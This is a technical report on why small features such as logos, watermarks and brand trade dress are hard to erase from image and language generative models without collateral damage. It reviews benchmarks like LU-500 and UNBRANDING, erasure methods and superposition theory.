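# Why small features are hard to remove from generative models without damaging the rest

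## What small features are, and how models are made to drop them

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained generative model, or the procedure that samples from it, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Researchers have tried it mostly on large targets, such as nudity, an artist's style or a whole class of objects. Some targets, such as logos, are much smaller. Given a prompt for a MacBook on a desk, an image generator may put an Apple logo on the lid even though the prompt doesn't mention one. The task is then to remove the logo and keep the laptop. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *LU-500*, a benchmark of 9,584 prompts built around the companies of the Fortune Global 500. They point out that a logo may cover only a few percent of the picture, yet a leftover stroke, typeface or colour pattern can still identify the brand. A method therefore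 has to remove almost every trace of the logo while changing almost nothing else, and none of the methods they tested did this.

One way to make a model drop a small feature is to delete the pictures that show it from the training data and train again. The makers of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in most of this research, did this with explicit images for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) then ran 4,703 risky prompts through the old and new versions. The old version produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the filtered one still produced 417. Because retraining takes so much computing and removes the feature only partly, researchers became interested in methods that work on a finished model.

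### Four meanings of "small"

A feature is a property of the input or output that a model represents, such as "contains an Apple logo". It can be small in at least four ways: it takes up little image area or text, it appears rarely in the training data, it is narrow in meaning, or it accounts for little of the training loss (the error that training reduces). A feature can be small in one of these ways but not in another, as the real examples in the table below show. Their placements are rough.

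| | Area or length | Frequency in training data | Breadth of meaning | Share of training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo of a large company | a few percent of the image | often high | one brand, though tied to many products and places | small in each image |
| Stock-photo watermark | a stamp or a line of text | high | next to none, and it sits on any subject | small in each image, summed over many images |
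| Rare token | one token | low | varies | high where it occurs, tiny in total |
| Single fact | a few words | anything from very low to very high | narrow | tiny |

(A token is a word or word fragment from a language model's vocabulary.)

The Apple logo is small in area but common. Li and colleagues chose very large companies partly because web-scale training data probably contains their marks. A theory about rare features could therefore be correct for a rare token and still explain little about the logo on a MacBook.

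In *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found watermarks in 11 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from their test prompts, though they had not requested any. They call something that appears in a picture without being named in the prompt an implicit concept. They conjecture that the training pictures contained watermarks that the captions did not mention. These visible marks, which a model picks up by accident, are different from the hidden watermarks that companies add on purpose to trace AI output.

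### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder shrinks an image by a factor $f$ on each side into a grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. Training takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ at a strength that depends on a step number $t$, and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption $c$. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

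$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, repeating this step about 30 to 50 times. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

The loss adds up squared error over the whole grid with equal weight, so a small feature tends to account for a small share of it. With $f = 8$, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A logo 96 pixels on a side covers 12 by 12 of those positions, or 3.5 percent. If a network drew the logo badly and everything else well, only those positions would add much to the loss.

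The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. At each cross-attention layer, every position in the image grid supplies a query vector, and every token supplies a key and a value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The products of queries and keys measure how well each token fits each position. The softmax turns a position's scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the sum of the values under those weights. No token in the MacBook prompt stands for the logo, so the logo must come from the vectors for "MacBook" and the other tokens, or from layers that do not use the prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. They found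 that the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another and do not use the prompt, contributed car features to both.

One more device matters for removal. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

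This is classifier-free guidance. The scale $s$ is often around 7, which makes the image follow the prompt much more closely than the plain prediction would.

Most of the evidence on removal comes from models whose denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that narrows and then widens again. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of training-based methods in particular in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers instead, and Infinity predicts the image scale by scale, from coarse to fine, without diffusion. Results from U-Nets may or may not carry over to these models.

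### Keys and values in a language model

A language model has no picture to denoise, but its feed-forward layers (the blocks that process each token's vector separately, between the attention layers) have a structure that people have learned to read as a memory. For an input vector $x$, leaving out the constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each $k_i$ acts as a key: the better $x$ matches it, the more of the value $v_i$ goes into the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) put forward the conjecture that a key captures a pattern in the preceding text, or a set of patterns, and that its value represents which tokens tend to come next. The reading is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer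 as the same sum and notes that the number of entries is typically four times the number of dimensions of $x$.

If this reading holds, making a model forget a fact should require finding the keys that respond to the fact's subject and changing their output. A rank-one edit is about the smallest such change, since it alters a weight matrix's output along one direction, for one input direction. But when a key responds to a set of patterns, changing its output to remove one risks affecting the others.

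### Directions, and a tool for finding them

The vector that a layer produces is its activation. Researchers commonly assume that many features correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that the length of an activation $x$ along a unit vector $d$ measures how strongly the feature is present. To delete the feature one subtracts that component, $x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$. For another feature with direction $e$, the reading changes from $x \cdot e$ to

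$$x' \cdot e = x \cdot e - (x \cdot d)(d \cdot e)$$

The last term is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, deleting one feature also changes the readout of the other. This effect of one feature on the readout of another is called interference.

Finding the directions is a separate problem, and the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions:

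$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises active entries in $z$, so most of $z$ stays at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, ideally with one recognisable meaning. In *SAeUron* (2025), a removal method for image models built on this tool, an average of 1.9 entries per object was enough to recognise the object with high accuracy at most denoising steps. Randomly chosen entries also did far better than guessing, which suggests that the model's information about an object is not confined to those few entries.

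### How removal works

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts current methods into interventions during sampling, further training, and direct edits to the weights. Switching off internal units is worth treating as a fourth category, although it overlaps with the others.

The cheapest approach leaves the model alone and changes the guidance. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one:

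$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_+) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_-)$$

With "Apple logo" as $p_-$, each step subtracts the noise prediction for an Apple logo, scaled by the guidance strength $w$. The formula does not confine the subtraction to the lid of the laptop. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that timing matters too. On Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps, the influence of an unwanted noun peaked around step 5. In one successful case, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In a failed case, it reached the object at step 8, when the object had nearly formed. Starting early can disturb the layout and sometimes adds the unwanted object. For example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt in the first three steps put glasses on a face that would otherwise have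 had none.

Safety guidance refines the same subtraction. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the ordinary guidance and take away an extra term,

$$\gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

where $c_S$ is the description of the unwanted content. The factor $\mu$ applies element by element. It is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted content by at least a threshold $\lambda$, which spares some of the image. A warm-up period postpones the whole correction until the composition has settled. Later warm-up and a lower threshold protect the scene and weaken the removal.

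Fine-tuning builds the subtraction into the weights. The best-known version is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 paper on erasing concepts. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, $\theta$, until its prediction for the concept $c$ matches a target that points the other way:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

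The bracketed term is what the concept's name adds to the unprompted prediction for the partly denoised image $x_t$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes against it. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs only the concept's name, with no pictures. For small marks, it matters a great deal which weights are trained. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, so it mainly changes what happens when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u trains the other weights and affects the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it, but it also has wider effects. When the target was "Van Gogh", ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from other artists' pictures.

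In the same paper's test on ten object classes, erasing one class with ESD-u also damaged the others. An image classifier recognised the erased class in 78.2 percent of images before erasure and 12.6 percent afterwards, while average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. The French horn, a narrow concept, was removed almost completely, and erasing it did the most damage to other classes. The church mostly survived, and trying to erase it did the least. Stronger erasure also does more damage. In a separate test with nudity as the target, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

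Closed-form editing skips training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrite the matrices that produce keys and values in cross-attention. They pick a set $E$ of text vectors to redirect and a set $P$ to protect, and solve for the new matrix $W$ directly. In the form that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) give in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the solution minimises

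$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The first sum maps each unwanted concept $c_i$ to a harmless stand-in $c_i^*$ ("art" for an artist's name, say), the second holds the protected concepts in place, and the last term discourages any change at all. The edit takes under a minute. With protection for the remaining artists, the original method could erase 100 artists' styles before image quality suffered, but at 500 the pictures matched their prompts much less well. The MacBook poses a more basic problem, because the edit acts on text vectors and the prompt has none for the logo. Redirecting "MacBook" itself would presumably remove the laptop along with the logo.

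Ablation switches off the units inside the model that respond to the concept, whether neurons or sparse autoencoder entries. Kumar and colleagues use a similar method with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but approximates a layer's output from its input. They replace the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with the transcoder, then redirect the entries tied to the target. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that sparse autoencoders locate objects reliably, but that changing their entries directly often pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces and leaves severe visual artifacts.

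### What a fair test has to measure

Removal is measured by how much less often the target appears after the edit, and the result depends on how the prompt is worded. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) test each edited model with three kinds of prompt. When the erased concept is "horse", a direct prompt names the horse, an indirect one mentions a jockey at a racetrack without naming the animal, and a third asks for a donkey. If the indirect prompt still produces a horse, that counts as a leak. Indirect prompts are the normal case for logos, since few people who want a picture of a laptop type the word "logo".

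The other half of the test measures collateral damage, which is any loss or degradation of content that the removal was meant to leave alone. It can affect unrelated content, the rest of the same scene, or neighbour concepts, which are close to the target in meaning or in the model's activations. A method can preserve unrelated content and still damage a neighbour concept such as the donkey. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks stress the strength of erasure and do little to check whether similar but distinct concepts survive. Checking the rest of the scene matters most when the target is a small mark. This check requires the same prompt and random seed before and after the removal, so that any difference comes from the removal.

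Two scores do most of this work for images. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space, and CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, either for two images or for an image and a text. It tracks subject matter. The scale needs some care: in LU-500 the score between a logo and its company's name is only about 0.32 before anyone removes anything, so a drop to 0.26 is larger than it looks. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares pixels. For two matching windows $x$ and $y$ it combines average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ for stability:

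$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

SSIM, averaged over all windows, is 1 for identical pictures. A picture of a different laptop on a different desk could have a high CLIP similarity to the original but a low SSIM. A harmless shift of the whole scene by a few pixels would also lower SSIM. Li and colleagues compute both scores on a crop around the logo, where low values are good, and on the full image, where high values are good.

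### Four views of the difficulty

This report sorts published claims about whether and why small features are hard to remove into four rough groups. The first view is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so a rare feature shares its direction with many others, and removing it disturbs them. The second is that damage depends on entanglement, the overlap between the internal states that produce the target and those that produce other concepts, and that size matters little. The third is that the removal methods are at fault, because they target a feature through a word or prompt, and for marks like watermarks the model doesn't reliably link the word to the mark. The fourth, opposing view is that small or rare features are easier to remove, because less of the model depends on them.

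## What happens when logos and brands are removed from image models

Most measurements of logo and brand removal come from two benchmarks. LU-500, from July 2026, tests removal of the printed mark, while UNBRANDING, from December 2025, covers everything that makes a brand recognisable, including the shape of the product.

### Removing the mark in LU-500

Li and colleagues started from the 2024 Fortune Global 500 list and had a language model write 20 prompts for each company. Ten were explicit prompts that asked for the logo outright, and ten were implicit prompts that described products, shops, packaging, websites or advertisements where the logo would probably appear. Human reviewers then removed prompts that read unnaturally or produced images without a verifiable logo of the right company, which left 4,748 explicit prompts and 4,836 implicit ones.

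The researchers generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 medium because earlier versions often garble complicated logos even without a removal method. They ran each prompt with and without the removal method, using the same random seed. The object detector OWLv2, which takes a text query such as "Apple logo", then drew a box around the most likely match in each picture. When the researchers checked the boxes by hand, 98 percent were right.

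Three of the five scores measure the boxed region: its CLIP similarity to the company's name, and the CLIP similarity and SSIM between the old and new boxes. The other two compare the full pictures. Lower scores are better in the first three columns below, and higher scores are better in the last two.

| Method (explicit prompts) | Logo vs. company name, CLIP | Logo before vs. after, CLIP | Logo before vs. after, SSIM | Whole image, CLIP | Whole image, SSIM |
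|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.32 | – | – | – | – |
| Negative prompt | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SLD, weakest | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| SLD, middle | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| SLD, strongest | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| SEGA, weakest | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| SEGA, middle | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SEGA, strongest | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
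| ProLU | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) is the thresholded form of guidance. SEGA (semantic guidance) is a closely related method that adjusts only the small share of elements in the noise prediction where the unwanted concept has the most influence. ProLU, the researchers' own baseline, rewrites the prompt without changing the generator.

The SLD rows show the trade-off most clearly. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the warm-up shrinks from seven of the 28 sampling steps to none, and the guidance strength rises from 2,000 to 5,000. The logo's similarity to the company name falls only from 0.32 to 0.28, while whole-image SSIM drops from 0.86 to 0.50. With implicit prompts, the similarity falls from 0.31 to 0.28 and SSIM from 0.83 to 0.47. At its weakest setting, SEGA preserves almost all of the image (SSIM 0.97), but the logo matches the company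 name as well as before.

How much removing a logo damages the rest of the image depends a good deal on the method. SLD's middle setting removes slightly more of the logo than a negative prompt does, yet it keeps whole-image SSIM at 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the negative prompt. The negative prompt acts on the entire picture from the first step, while SLD at that setting waits four steps and skips some elements. So at least part of the damage comes from how crudely a method applies its correction.

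At SLD's strongest setting, the boxed logo region shares almost no pixel structure with the original (SSIM 0.08), yet it still resembles the brand nearly as much as before. Both this pattern and the sample images are consistent with the model redrawing the logo. Simple marks such as Apple's came out blurred, resized or bent, and lettering such as Coca-Cola's became illegible near-text. In scenes with several Tesla badges, some methods changed only the most prominent one.

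### How much of the change is damage

Whole-image SSIM measures change, which need not be damage. ProLU, though built for another purpose, serves as a control because its images come from an unmodified model given a slightly different prompt. Its SSIM is still only 0.55 and its whole-image CLIP similarity 0.71, close to the 0.50 and 0.75 that SLD gets at its strongest setting. These two scores alone are therefore not enough to tell an image spoiled by heavy guidance from a good image of a similar scene.

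Li and colleagues report visible artifacts and shifted backgrounds under strong guidance, so some of the change is real damage, but the scores don't measure how much. It would be useful to also run the same guidance against an object absent from the scene, such as a bicycle, and measure how much the image still changes.

It is also uncertain how much of the logo was removed. CLIP scores vary within a narrow range, so the fall from 0.32 to 0.28 may be larger than it looks. But the benchmark sets the local score to zero whenever the detector finds no logo, so an average of 0.28 could mean that the logo vanished from one picture in eight and kept its score of 0.32 in the rest, or that it faded slightly in all of them. The share of pictures with no detectable logo would distinguish these outcomes, which are very different for a company's lawyers.

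ProLU has the best removal scores in the table, and it works by rewriting the prompt. One language-model agent deletes or replaces anything in the prompt that might evoke the brand, a second checks and repairs the result, and a third makes a final pass. On implicit prompts, this lowered the logo's similarity to the company name from 0.316 to 0.263. Without the first agent the score was 0.306, while removing the third made no difference. A large part of the trigger is therefore in words like "MacBook". But if the user asks for a MacBook and the rewritten prompt asks for a plain laptop, the logo disappears because the request has changed, and the model can still draw it as well as before.

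Li and colleagues also tested two methods that change the model's weights on the implicit prompts, each with the older model that its official code supports.

| Model | Method | Logo vs. company name, CLIP | Logo before vs. after, CLIP | Whole image, CLIP | Whole image, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ProLU | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
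| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Forget-Me-Not | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ProLU | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the model to pay less attention to the concept's words. These numbers are hard to interpret. ESD's 0.24 looks like better removal than anything SLD achieved, but the mark after removal is also very similar to the mark before (0.89). The most likely explanation is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 never drew a convincing logo. The researchers also tested ESD-x, which mostly affects prompts that name the target, on prompts chosen because they don't name it. They left ESD-u out of the comparison.

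LU-500 shows that these methods do badly on logos, but its largest gap is that it can't establish that small targets are harder to remove than large ones. It doesn't test horses, churches or other large objects under the same protocol, and its correlations with logo area only compare small logos with bigger ones.

An earlier study, *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), tested 11 removal methods on 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including both a logo and large objects. Its first score is zero for any picture that still shows the target. Otherwise, the score is the similarity between captions of the pictures made before and after removal. For the Starbucks logo, all 11 methods scored between 0.94 and 0.97, so the logo never survived. For "cat", three methods scored zero, and for "dog", most methods left the animal in a large share of the pictures. On indirect prompts that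 had made the original model produce the target, eight of the 11 methods scored zero for "dog", while the lowest score for the Starbucks logo was 0.51.

This result is the reverse of what LU-500 suggests, but two problems weaken it as evidence. The model is again Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose logos are poor enough that a small disturbance may make them unrecognisable. The caption score also barely reflects damage to the scene. One method, SDD, ruined the model's output on unrelated prompts so badly that its overall score was zero, yet it still got 0.95 on the Starbucks logo. Nor did ease of removal depend on the target's area in the image. A golf ball, a petrol pump, a tench (a kind of fish) and Angela Merkel were all as easy to remove as the logo when the prompt named them. Those targets all have a narrow meaning, whereas "cat" and "dog" cover many different pictures.

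### A BMW without its badge

People recognise a brand by its trade dress as well as its logo. Trade dress is the legal term for the look of a product or its packaging when that look identifies the maker. The standard example is the curved Coca-Cola bottle. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around trade dress, with 1,759 prompts for 12 brands, including carmakers, airlines, and drinks and sportswear brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts name it and up to 100 only hint at it, for instance by asking for a German car.

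For each picture, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) picks one of the 12 brands or "no brand", using the logo, silhouette, colours and anything else visible. Brand presence is the share of pictures in which it picks the target brand. To measure preservation, the researchers had a vision-language model rate the similarity of the old and new pictures from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore missing logos and changes of style. They rejected SSIM for this purpose because it penalises changes that removing a brand requires.

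In one experiment, the researchers painted out every round badge in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. The judge still identified all 99 as BMWs, from the twin "kidney" grille and the lines of the body. The judge does sometimes see brands where there are none, but it named a brand in only 21 percent of 1,200 pictures of generic products, and anyone who knows cars would probably recognize the BMWs too. Removing the logo perfectly would therefore not improve the benchmark result for this brand.

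This complicates the idea that a brand is a small feature. A BMW's badge is small in area, but the brand is spread over the grille, the headlights and the outline of the car, which together take up much of the picture. The brand is still narrow in meaning, since it refers to one company. A method could therefore succeed at LU-500's task and fail at this one, or do the reverse and produce a generic car with a BMW badge.

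It also makes removal harder to distinguish from collateral damage. A new grille is damage if the target is the badge, but intended if the target is the brand. The UNBRANDING similarity scale does not fully solve this problem. An image scores 7 to 9 points when the logo is gone and the geometry matches, but only 4 to 6 when it shows the same type of object in a different version. A model that answered every BMW prompt with a convincing car of no particular make would score in the lower range.

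Brand presence rises with newer generators, from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.62 for SDXL (a larger successor) and about 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The increase varies widely by brand. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, Apple rose from 0.34 to 0.81, Puma from 0.36 to 0.96 and Adidas from 0.33 to 0.77, while Emirates (0.93 to 0.96) and Audi (0.50 to 0.53) changed little. With some exceptions, brands that depend on a small mark gained the most, and airlines and carmakers, which can also be recognized by their liveries and body shapes, gained less. A possible explanation is that older models had already learned the large cues and newer ones have become better at the small ones. Removal results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore weak evidence about small marks.

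The table gives a selection of the removal results. Base rates differ slightly between runs.

| Model | Method | Brand presence before | Brand presence after | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD-x | 47% | 24% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDD | 44% | 1% | 3% |
| SDXL | Negative prompt | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| SDXL | Closed-form editing | 54% | 32% | 66% |
| SDXL | ESD-u | 58% | 0% | 0% |
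| FLUX.1-dev | Negative prompt | 75% | 73% | 83% |
| FLUX.1-dev | ESD-x | 75% | 18% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | EraseAnything | 70% | 58% | 71% |

Every method either leaves most of the brand or loses most of the picture, and closed-form editing on SDXL is the best compromise. Malarz and colleagues combine similarity to the original pictures, $S$, and remaining brand presence, $B$, into a single quality score, $U = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,(1 - B)$. This score is best ignored, because an untouched model would score higher than every method tested. Closed-form editing on SDXL has the top score, 67 percent. For the same run, the untouched model has perfect similarity to itself and a brand presence of 0.54, so it would get $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.54)$, or 73 percent. ESD-u on SDXL gets 50 percent even though its pictures had nothing left in common with the originals.

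The two columns are more informative when read separately. For example, negative prompts on SDXL changed the pictures noticeably but removed almost none of the branding. For closed-form editing, the researchers redirected each brand's name to its general category ("BMW" to "car") and switched off the protection for other concepts, so the method may work better than its row suggests. The edit should have little effect on prompts that don't name the brand, which are the majority here.

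Language models have the same problem with text. In *LLM Unbranding*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) count a slogan, a founder story or a description of a red label with white script as textual trade dress. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, a fixed instruction to avoid the target brand. The share of answers that named the brand fell from 50 to 3 percent, but the share containing trade dress fell only from 37 to 22 percent. Searching for better instructions lowered the trade dress share to 11 percent. Four methods that retrain the weights were much worse at suppressing the name, and one of them, NPO, barely changed either share on this model. A brand name is a small target, only one or two words long, but removing it still leaves much of the brand's trade dress in the text.

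### Newer methods and newer generators

FLUX's architecture partly explains the poor results on that model. ESD-x and closed-form editing both work on cross-attention layers. *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, since text and image pass through shared attention, and that methods carried over from Stable Diffusion tend to remove a concept only partially. EraseAnything, an earlier method designed for FLUX's type of model, kept much more of the picture than ESD-x in the UNBRANDING test, but it also kept most of the branding.

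Better training can improve the trade-off. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, fine-tune a model so that its whole sequence of denoising steps for the target prompt matches the one for a harmless prompt. ESD instead corrects single steps picked at random. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they removed the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. Averaged over the three, ESD scored 94 out of 100 for removal but only 59 when the score also counted what should have stayed. EraseFlow scored 82 and 76. The test is small, with ten prompts per target, and wings are not a small feature. Still, EraseFlow removed somewhat less than ESD and preserved much more of the rest of the picture, which suggests that removing a detail doesn't have to cause a fixed amount of damage.

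There is also evidence that erasure can stay local. *Mosaic* (2026), which presents a method for erasing several concepts at once, erased single concepts with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, and compared the original and edited models' predictions at each sampling step. The predictions differed mainly where the target was, most strongly in the early and middle steps, and the rest of the picture hardly changed. Nobody has run this comparison on LU-500's prompts, so it is unknown whether erasing a badge a few dozen pixels wide would also stay local.

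The most successful logo removal so far has been in generators that, like language models, produce their output as a long sequence of tokens, in this case image tokens. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them: Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. A frozen copy of the model first generates a picture for the target prompt. At every position in the sequence, the method compares the copy's predictions for the next token with and without the prompt, given the same picture so far. It then trains the edited model towards a distribution shifted away from the target. Because this changes the whole distribution, it also suppresses near-copies of a logo that other token combinations would produce.

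The test used 556 Coca-Cola prompts, and three vision-language models voted on whether the logo was visible. The method reduced logo detection from 95 to 5 percent on Liquid, from 99 to 4 percent on Emu3-Gen and from 88 to 0.2 percent on Janus-Pro. With negative prompts, detection stayed between 58 and 74 percent. The same method worked much less well on gore, a much broader target, which was still detected at rates of 39, 57 and 78 percent on the three models. On Liquid, training took 30 steps for the logo and 1,000 for gore. The two targets had different detectors, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the detectors.

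The wording of the target made a large difference. Emu3-Gen's detection rate ended at 4 percent when the training prompt was "Coca-Cola logo" and at 91 percent when it was a careful description of flowing white script on a red background. For nudity, the longer description worked better. The models evidently associate Coca-Cola's famous name closely with its logo, so a less famous company's name may not work as well.

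Shakibania and colleagues checked for side effects on 10,000 unrelated prompts. Image quality was nearly unchanged on Liquid, slightly better on Janus-Pro and somewhat worse on Emu3-Gen. They did not score whether the rest of each Coca-Cola scene was preserved, which is the part of the problem LU-500 was designed to expose. In their sample pictures from Liquid, the can loses its red and white design along with the lettering and becomes a generic can. This meets UNBRANDING's definition of success, although LU-500's whole-image scores would count it as a loss.

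## First view: rare features share directions with many others

The Coca-Cola can may have lost its red and white design because the model stores the design and the lettering in a way that ties them together, or because the removal method was too imprecise. The first view concerns storage. Superposition means that feature directions can't all be perpendicular. If rare features have the directions that overlap most with others, deleting one should disturb other features. A feature is "small" here if it is rare in the training data or accounts for little of the training loss. The area it covers in an image matters only through its effect on the loss.

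### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks so simple that they could look at every direction. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

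$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden state $h$, and output $i$ measures $h$ along that same direction. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A negative bias $b$ also cuts off small positive ones. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

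Suppose that only one feature is on, with value 1. Summed over which feature that is, the loss has two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

The first part shrinks when more features have a full-length direction. The second part, interference, grows when directions overlap. Without the ReLU, storing more than $m$ features never helps, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, a negative overlap does harm only when both features are on together, which seldom happens if both are rare.

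Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network with two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually on, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out the least important. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

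### Dedicated, shared or dropped

The smallest case can be solved by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a network with one hidden dimension and two features, each on with probability $p$ and otherwise off. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, the expected error is $p$. If it stores them in opposite directions, the ReLU recovers both correctly unless they are on together, when they cancel and the network misses both. The expected error is then $2p^2$. With $p = 0.01$, the expected error is 0.01 when the network ignores a feature and 0.0002 when the features share the dimension.

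Unequal features make the three outcomes easier to see. If the first feature is on with probability $p_1$ and the importances are $I_1$ and $I_2$, sharing beats dropping the second feature when

$$p_1 < \frac{I_2}{I_1 + I_2}$$

A feature that is on most of the time is therefore poorly suited to sharing a dimension, and it gets one to itself if it is important enough. Two rare features of similar importance share a dimension. If the second feature is only a hundredth as important as the first, they share only when the first is on less than about 1 percent of the time, and otherwise the network drops the second. Shi and colleagues describe the same three outcomes in a different toy model with a quadratic loss, so the outcomes don't depend on the details of this one.

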